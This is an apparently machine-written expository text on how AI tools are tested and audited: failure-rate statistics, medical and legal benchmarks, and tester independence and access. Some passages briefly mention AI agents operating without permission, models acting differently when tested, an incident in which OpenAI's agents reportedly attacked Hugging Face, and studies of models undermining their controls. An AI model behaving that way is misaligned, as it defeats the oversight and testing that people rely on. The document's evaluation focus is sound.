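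A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate but easily misses rare faults. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice whenever a patient mentions a certain pair of drugs, which happens in one conversation out of 5,000. A sample of 500 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a conversation. A pharmacist who knows that the two drugs interact badly could find the fault in a few minutes. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *First, do NOHARM* that experts who review a sample of a medical AI's answers can judge the harm in those answers but can't systematically detect the rare, severe failures that matter most.

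One confirmed failure is enough to justify a repair. But replacing staff with the system, or letting them stop checking its output, requires an estimate of how often it fails. So does choosing between two systems that both have known faults. User complaints rarely provide one, because nobody knows how many times the system was used.

Past use is a poor guide to how often a system will fail when somebody stands to gain from the failure. If a certain lie gets a prescribing program to renew a patient's opioids, the share of past patients who told that lie does little to predict next month's share, because people who want opioids will tell each other about it. How easily a motivated person can find the lie matters more, and only a search can show that.

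Testers can also combine the two methods. A search may show which type of case a system gets wrong, and a clinic's records may show how common that type is. If a tool fails on 80% of questions about worsening asthma attacks, and these make up 2 of every 1,000 questions, it will fail on about 1.6 questions per 1,000 from this fault alone. The total could be much higher if the search missed other faults.

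### The rule of three

Testers who sample a fairly reliable system will often see no failures, but this does not mean its failure rate is zero. Statisticians have a simple rule for how high the rate could still be.

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of cases. The cases must be representative of real use, and independent, so that the result of one doesn't make another more or less likely to fail. Each case goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

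(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred cases without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases. If the sample contains a single failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases.

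The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, though in practice the difference is often small. A Bayesian who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely gets almost the same bound, and one who has good earlier evidence of reliability can justify a lower bound.

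The table gives the chance that a system will produce a clean record, for several true failure rates.

| True failure rate | 250 cases | 3,000 cases | 30,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 74% | 5% |

### Utah's first 250 renewals

Utah offers a real example of such a sample. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives Doctronic 12 months of relief from some state rules so that its AI program can renew patients' prescriptions. According to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the program may handle 191 medications. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and after that the program renews drugs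 in the class by itself. According to Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician was still reviewing every refill in April 2026.

Suppose the physicians review 250 renewals in a class and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A program that fails once in 100 cases would get through this review with no failures about 8% of the time. If it failed at that rate in all of 20 classes, and each class got the same review, the chance that at least one class would show no failures is about 82%.

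These figures assume that the physicians catch every error. If they notice only half, the 1.2% becomes 2.4%. Some errors may be impossible for them to notice, such as a renewal for a patient who has become pregnant but was never asked about it. The first 250 patients may also differ from later ones, perhaps because people who sign up early for an AI prescription service are younger and healthier. The failure rate is also an average, so it can be far too low for some patients, just as an average error rate may mislead a court about one defendant. If one patient in 250 has a condition that the program always handles wrongly, there is a 37% chance that none of the 250 patients the physicians review will have it.

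Accounts of the scheme also differ. The pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems says the first phase covers the first 250 patients in the whole system, followed by 1,000 patients whose renewals physicians check afterwards. If the first 250 were spread evenly over ten drug classes, each class would have only 25 clean cases, which could not rule out a failure rate of up to about 11%. All 1,250 clean cases together would lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate to 0.24%, but the later checks would come too late to stop a bad renewal from reaching a pharmacy.

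The gate would still almost certainly expose a program that fails once in 20 cases, and one that fails once in 50 would get through only 0.6% of the time. Whether a 1.2% failure rate is tolerable depends on how serious the failures are. It may be fine if most of them send a patient to a doctor unnecessarily, especially as patients who run out of blood pressure pills also come to harm. It would be far too high for a mistake that could kill. Checking 30,000 renewals at two minutes each would take one physician about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a working year. That is expensive for each drug class, but not absurd for a service that might handle millions of renewals.

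### Testing for very high reliability

In some industries, even 30,000 clean cases would be far too few. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, supporting this with testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand. The requirement isn't excessive, because by an estimate they mention, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft would have many such critical systems.

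They also argue that finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In test data from a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from about 289 units to 1,054.

This is because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Once engineers have fixed those, the remaining faults rarely appear, and fixing one improves the program very little. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. On this account, the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble, so each repair removes some of the confidence gained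 from earlier running.

Besides test results, engineers can point to a simple design, careful working methods or a mathematical proof, and some certification schemes ask developers to assemble all the evidence into a reasoned case. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining evidence raises the level of reliability that can be shown, but not, in their view, by enough to solve the problem. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) reported promising research but still thought it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability soundly before software goes into operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating systems at its most demanding safety level, while stating that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

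Proof has become much more powerful since then, but it needs an exact statement of what to prove. As Konrad and colleagues put it, formal checks are decisive only inside a specified formal system. An engineer could prove that a program converts micrograms to milligrams correctly, but not that it gives good advice to a frightened patient with chest pain, because nobody has an exact definition of good advice in that situation.

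A better reply for medicine is that most tools don't need to be as reliable as aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini themselves give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to be prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If physicians make a certain error once in 50 cases, 150 representative cases without that error are enough to suggest that a program does better. Littlewood and Strigini's argument still applies to rare, catastrophic errors, such as a fatal dose that a pharmacist would let through once in a million prescriptions.

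Large tests are also much easier to run than they were in 1993. Another AI model can write 30,000 test cases and mark the answers overnight. However, invented cases are not a sample of real use, and a marker that overlooks a certain kind of error will overlook it throughout the test. Real use of a popular tool can supply enough cases within days, provided somebody learns what happened to the patients, but that evidence arrives after people have started to rely on the tool.

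### NOHARM

NOHARM, a medical benchmark built by Wu and colleagues, falls somewhere between a random sample and a search for faults. They began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care physicians asked specialists for advice about patients. Three physicians looked through random draws of these and picked 149 cases that had enough detail and mattered clinically. Specialists then reviewed the cases and often amended them, and the final benchmark contained 100, ten from each of ten specialties. The researchers also changed details to prevent patients from being recognised.

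For each case, three physicians independently rated dozens of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a certain antibiotic. A system made an error if it recommended something harmful or left out something needed. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In the latest version, from 2026, the share of cases in which a system's advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The main comparison covers 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, so every system was better than no advice.

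Wu and colleagues describe their figures as indicators for the selected cases and not as real-world event rates, so 2.9% is not an estimate of how often patients come to harm. The cases come from physicians' written consultations with specialists about puzzling patients, so they leave out emergencies, hospital patients and the easy questions that fill most of a clinic's day. Taking ten cases from each specialty also gives a rare kind of question the same weight as a common one. The automatic marker was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. On the other hand, the team supplied missing information that a real physician might have had to look for, which probably made the cases easier.

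NOHARM also has fewer independent cases than its 1,100 tasks suggest. Each of its 100 original cases comes with ten variants containing changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, which shows how fragile their advice is. But a model that fails on one version of a case tends to fail on the others. Given the correlations that Wu and colleagues report, the usual formula for clustered samples makes the 1,100 tasks equivalent to only about 115 to 185 independent ones. Wu and colleagues' margins of error allow for this. Even a perfect record on the 100 original cases would not rule out a severe-harm rate of up to 3%, and that limit would apply only to consultations like these.

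For a human comparison, the researchers recruited 101 generalist physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to the model GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but these still scored below those of the leading models working alone. Physicians who used the provided model exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and they often left out sound recommendations it had given them. So a hospital can't infer how safe a physician with an AI assistant will be from the assistant's own score. The comparison used an overall score that combines harmful and missing advice, and the physicians were volunteers who had answered notices on social media and mailing lists. They were also generalists, whereas the AI would often take the place of the specialist who answered the original letter.

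The team ran its automated tests in May and June 2026 and keeps a public leaderboard for later models. The older numbers still circulate, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper about another medical benchmark, quoted the 24.6% maximum in November. Because the best and worst systems in the same study differed eightfold, a hospital can learn very little from that maximum about the particular system it wants to buy.

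### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice on how urgently people needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and examination findings, and varied each version in 16 ways, making 960 prompts. The variations changed the patient's race and gender, and whether the prompt included obstacles to getting care or a remark that might sway the chatbot's judgement. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to decide the right answers, on a scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once.

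The best-known result is that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues based this figure on 64 answers, 33 of them wrong, but all 64 came from two scenarios. The chatbot got 28 of 32 answers wrong for a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 wrong for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the asthma case, it identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood but treated this as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

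When a reviewer at the journal questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tried four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot got all 128 answers right. Pooling the six scenarios would give 33 errors in 192 answers, or 17%, but this is no better an estimate than 52%, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers happened to write. The perfect score isn't very reassuring either. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2% for 128 independent cases, but the answers came from only four scenarios. Even if those were a random draw, four cases without an error would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The same reviewer made this point about the whole study, arguing that the chatbot hadn't really faced 960 tests if most of the variations didn't affect its answers.

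The study worked well as a search for faults. It showed that the chatbot could recognise a warning sign and still give advice that might kill someone, which is reason enough to fix it. But the study has almost no value as an estimate of how often this happens, and Ramaswamy and colleagues came to call it a stress test. They had no data on real use, and their prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters even where it would normally have asked the patient a question first. They suggest that the 52% is probably a lower bound, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than physicians do. That would be plausible if real emergencies had the same mix of cases as the study. The real rate could be far lower if most emergencies are more like the textbook cases, or if people call an ambulance without consulting a chatbot.

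Another of their findings shows why it helps to test more cases after a search finds a fault. ChatGPT Health can display a crisis message to people who mention suicide. In one scenario, where the person had thought of a method, the message appeared all 16 times when the prompt left out laboratory results and never when it included them. The results seemed to suppress the message. At a reviewer's request, the team expanded the test to seven scenarios, and the pattern did not hold. The message appeared in only 41 of 224 answers, and in two scenarios it appeared more often with laboratory results than without. It never appeared in four of the scenarios, two of which involved a person who had identified a method. The expanded test showed that the fault was wider than the team had thought and that their first explanation was wrong.

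No physicians, nurses or patients took the same test, so the results can't show whether a person would have done better. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, and one of NOHARM's many authors, says in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test will be how such systems perform in actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage.

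The main tests ran from January 9 to 11 on a version that, according to the team's log, used a small model, GPT-5 mini, so the result is weak evidence about later models. It also doesn't apply to other products. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, put triage questions to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, and found that its mistakes leaned towards caution. Their summary repeats that ChatGPT Health got 51.6% of true emergencies wrong, but someone who read only that sentence would be unlikely to realize that the figure is about two patients.

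### Coverage

A failure rate applies only to the kinds of cases the test included. Coverage is how much of the range of inputs, users and harms the testing reached. For ordinary software, engineers can measure how much of the code their tests ran. That measurement is of little use for a language model, which runs much the same code for every question. So testers have to decide which differences between cases matter, and they may leave out one that nobody has thought of.

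A test may also include a group without producing much evidence about it. Ramaswamy and colleagues included Black and white patients in equal numbers and found no statistically significant difference in how often the chatbot underestimated their needs. In the relevant cases, it did so in 19 of 112 for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. With so few errors, their analysis was compatible with the odds of an error for Black patients being anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for white patients. They say the finding doesn't demonstrate equal treatment.

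Tests of medical AI have often covered gaps in knowledge better than other sources of harm. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions about matters such as privacy, misspelled records and users who insist on something false. All 16 models in the study did worse on these than on ordinary medical knowledge questions. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the questions did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison.

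The models scored worst on racial equity, averaging 0.11, with none above 0.5. A model counted as equitable if its prediction of a patient's costs or risk of death stayed the same when the researchers changed only the patient's race, ethnicity or sex. This standard is debatable for sex, since men and women differ in their risk of death, but it is easier to defend for race. A hospital that looked only at knowledge scores would have missed these results.

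Konrad and colleagues use the word in another sense when they propose that developers and regulators report "Verification Coverage" beside capability scores. Their measure applies to a particular use of a system and consists of six yes-or-no questions:

- Does real use stay within the purpose that somebody authorised?
- Can anyone check the outputs?
- Does anyone monitor failures after release?
- Is a named party accountable?
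- Can the people affected get reasons and appeal?
- Are there rules, set in advance, for withdrawing the system?

A single "no" is enough for authorization to be withheld, and they want the full set of answers published because an average could hide a missing safeguard. They also rate whole fields under the same six headings, and they judge American medicine strong on authorization and checking but weak on monitoring. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 62 (9%) had documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after release.

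The proposal would draw attention to safeguards that capability scores leave out. But it grades the arrangements around a system, and only its first question has much to do with the range of cases. None of the questions covers how many cases were tested or how often the system failed. Utah's agreement, for example, names a responsible company, gives patients somewhere to complain and requires monthly reports that include how often physicians agreed with the program. It would earn credit under several headings whether the physicians had reviewed 250 renewals or 30,000. Anyone deciding whether to let the program work alone would also need to know how many independent cases were tested, how they were chosen, how many failed and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate.

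## Independence of the testers and the access they are given

A hospital has to trust whoever tested an AI tool to report accurately how many cases the test included and how many the tool got wrong. That means trusting the vendor if the vendor's own staff ran the test. If outsiders ran it, the hospital also needs to know what influence the vendor had over them and how much of the system they could see.

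### Four parts of independence

A tester can work for a different organisation and still depend on the vendor. The vendor may pay her, decide what she tests, decide what she publishes, or have the power to end her work. Any one of these can, on its own, ruin a clean report's value as evidence.

The best-known example of payment compromising a tester's independence comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, could inspect the books and refuse to approve the accounts. But Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so a refusal would have put about $52 million a year at risk. Andersen approved the accounts, which hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

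AI companies haven't solved the problem of evaluators' financial dependence on them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture could survive losing the contract, but the payments might still influence the managers who run that part of its business.

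A vendor that controls the scope of a test can undermine it even when nobody pays the testers. Suppose a university team attacks a hospital chatbot for free and may publish whatever it likes, but the vendor has given it accounts that accept questions only about adults. If the team found no serious faults, its report would be honest but of no use to a children's ward. The limit does little harm if the team states it prominently in the report, but a lot if the vendor advertises only that a university found no serious faults.

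A vendor that controls publication can hire several testing teams and publish only a favorable report. If one team detects 80% of serious faults, its clean report lowers a 30% chance of such a fault to 8%. But the vendor could hire five such teams, working independently, and show buyers a single clean report if it gets any. A faulty tool would then get at least one clean report 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so the report buyers see would lower the chance of a fault only to 22%. The team that wrote it may have done nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from choosing auditors this way.

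A vendor's power to end an evaluation may influence the testers even if the vendor never uses it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, ran a pilot in early 2026 to test whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw without public notice before agreeing to the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That may have been ordinary caution, but a tester that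 didn't need good relationships with the companies might have published more.

### What a fault-finder stands to gain

Adversarial testers have their own biases, which give them a reason to exaggerate. A defence lawyer wants to discredit the evidence against her client, a journalist wants a story, and a rival company wants customers. A security firm, like the one that tested Utah's prescription vendor, can use a dramatic finding to advertise its services.

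Their bias is still easier to correct than a seller's, because a buyer can check a reported fault by reproducing it, but can check a seller's claim to have found nothing only by repeating the whole search. Courts face the same difficulty when the developers of DNA software also wrote the studies that support it.

Reproducing a fault in an AI system is often hard because many systems give different answers to the same question. A fault that appears in 2% of attempts has about a 67% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts. A vendor that tries 20 times and sees nothing may conclude in good faith that the tester made it up. Testers therefore need to record how many attempts they made, as well as the one that produced the fault.

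Reproducing a fault confirms that it exists, but a biased tester can still mislead people about how common it is or what it means. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. ProPublica published its data, so anyone could repeat the calculation. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both races. Both findings can be true of the same program, and the argument was about which kind of fairness a court should want.

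A hostile tester's failure to find faults in a tool would be excellent evidence in the tool's favor, because the tester wanted to find them. But hostile testers have little reason to publish such a result. A rival that spent six months attacking a tool without success will probably say nothing, so buyers won't learn that the tool passed. Buyers could get these results if testers announced their plans beforehand and promised to publish whatever they found.

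### Levels of access

Someone with black-box access can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was an early statement that this isn't enough. At the time, outside audits of leading companies' private models consisted mostly of black-box testing, sometimes with a short document describing the model. Casper and colleagues distinguish several deeper kinds of access, which allow testers to draw different conclusions.

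| Access | What the tester gets | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | The system failed, or did not fail, on the inputs she tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word | How close the system came to a different answer |
| White-box | The whole model, which she can take apart and retrain | Whether it resists much stronger attacks, and whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out |
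| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, details of deployment and the company's own test results | Why a fault arose, and whether the company's claims match its records |

Testers with white-box access are more likely to find a model's flaws because they can see its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and so work towards an input that makes the model fail. Black-box testers, who don't have the weights, have to guess or try huge numbers of variations. If a model withstands both kinds of attack, the white-box result is therefore stronger evidence that it is robust.

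Black-box testers also can't test a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to recommend a lethal dose, the refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter that blocked the model's answer. A slightly different wording might get past the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing what caused the bad answers.

Testers with white-box access still need company records. Even with a complete copy of a model, they can't tell whether the test cases were in its training data. If they were, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them. Testers also can't tell from the model whether the company's own staff had already found the same faults.

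Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is mostly right for some medical tools. A hospital that wants to know how often a program misses tumours will learn more from running it on 5,000 scans with known outcomes than from inspecting its weights. Deeper access helps most when a sample of ordinary cases would not reveal a fault, or when a system may behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested.

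The timing of access matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because such problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, had an interest in this conclusion, and seven weeks later it announced a contract to work inside OpenAI. The point about timing is still sound, because testers who examine only the finished model cannot find a fault in the training process unless it has left a visible trace.

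Companies object that deep access could leak their secrets. In response, Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it, along with using secure rooms and legal agreements. These measures solve much of the security problem, but they give the company more control over the tester. A tester in a secure room at the company's offices works under a contract that the company helped to write, whereas anyone who buys an ordinary account can test a chatbot at home and publish the results that night.

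### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits of "frontier" AI developers on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that outsiders can tell shallow audits from deep ones. The grade depends mainly on how much the auditors have to take on trust. Frontier developers are those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best in the world.

| Level | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
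|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy. Auditors can speak mainly about one particular system | The best existing practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Less. Auditors see more private information and examine the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again. Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
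| AAL-4 | None on any important point. Auditors can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

A company can pass an audit at either feasible level if it deceives the auditors well enough, for example by handing over selected records or letting them test a better-behaved model than the one its staff use. People who rely on an AAL-1 report therefore assume that the company isn't committing fraud, much as they do when they sign an ordinary contract. That assumption is usually correct, and courts can punish a company that violates it. But an honest company can be wrong about its own systems, and an auditor who relies heavily on its account may repeat the mistake.

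Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies because harm can come from a model that the developer never releases, or from careless security around a good one. Auditors would interview staff and read records of safety decisions. They would choose their own measures and criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

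These recommendations would create a lot of work for auditors, and the paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which all do such work. That is a reason to check what the recommendations would cost, though people with no stake in auditing have little experience of what access auditors need. For medicine and government, the most useful suggestion may be to write audit requirements into public purchasing, with stricter requirements where the stakes are high. A health service with a large budget has the bargaining power to insist on terms, which a researcher lacks.

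### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six members of METR's staff office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. According to 春夏冬, the METR team does not get customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, details of how the models are built. Anthropic told its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

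Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier see only what they need to answer a narrow question, and must get approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may remove information in categories agreed beforehand. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories, but METR may tell the public what access it had.

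In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one of the company's reports for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto or redact their work. It did neither. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but 春夏冬 reports that they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. After reading the private version of the report, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and they recommended releasing four of the items redacted from the public version.

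METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact evidence and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that some is missing but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

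*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small discrepancy that only someone with both versions of a report could have found. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. The public statement was accurate but left most readers with the wrong impression. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

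On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes its work closer to consultancy than to scrutiny on the public's behalf.

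The table compares the two companies' terms. Those at OpenAI vary by assessor.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each project |
| Further access | Open by default, outside a few excluded categories | Transluce may ask, and OpenAI decides |
| Publication | No veto | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside the company |
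| Redaction | Agreed categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls into them | Confidential information, but in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | No right to delay among the reported terms | Disclosure periods before publication |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the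 relationships.

Restrictions on conversations with employees are more serious than they may look, because employees can tell an assessor things the company didn't think worth writing down, such as which test everyone privately distrusts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rule that it may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence least likely to appear in company files.

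OpenAI's terms have some advantages. Transluce takes no payment from the company beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings. A delay before publication can also be sensible. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked for time to fix problems first, which is normal practice for a flaw that criminals could exploit. A delay would be harder to justify for a fault that is already stopping people's benefits, since those people could protect themselves if they knew about it.

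Anthropic's terms are better on access, but both sets of terms depend on the company's continued consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. A bank, by contrast, can't tell its regulator's examiners to leave. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

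METR's behaviour so far is some evidence that it will not go easy on its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had published the original and updated versions of an earlier review, with an appendix on the differences. Still, all these disagreements were about risks that METR and Anthropic both considered low, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

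A hospital could copy these terms of access when it buys a diagnostic tool. The contract could give an outside team the vendor's error logs, limit redactions to listed categories, and let the team report what it asked for and did not get. The hospital would learn little about its own software from the work itself, which mostly concerns whether models deceive people or escape control.

### Legal research tools

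In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Legal publishers responded with tools that look up real documents before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, tested such claims. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025.

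The researchers wrote just over 200 questions and registered their plan in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or cited a source that did not support what it said. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 17% of the questions. Thomson Reuters' main research tool, on Westlaw, hallucinated on 33%, and GPT-4, a general model with no legal database, on 43%. One question asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had dissented, although she had been in the majority.

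LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense even if a link led to a real case that didn't support the answer. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would miss the mistake. The advertising therefore encouraged lawyers to stop checking when further checking was most useful.

Access affected the results. Thomson Reuters turned down repeated requests to test its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the preprint covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a library of practical guides. Critics reasonably complained that this was the wrong tool for many of the questions, but the researchers had tested what they could get. After the preprint came out, the company gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

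Thomson Reuters said its product was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used it. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford study, whose questions included false premises and other traps and so were not a sample of ordinary legal work. But outside lawyers could check only the Stanford questions, not the company's. With about 200 questions, the margins of error run from roughly 12% to 23% for LexisNexis and from 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so the difference between them was unlikely to be due to chance. The rates are too old to use for choosing a tool in late 2026.

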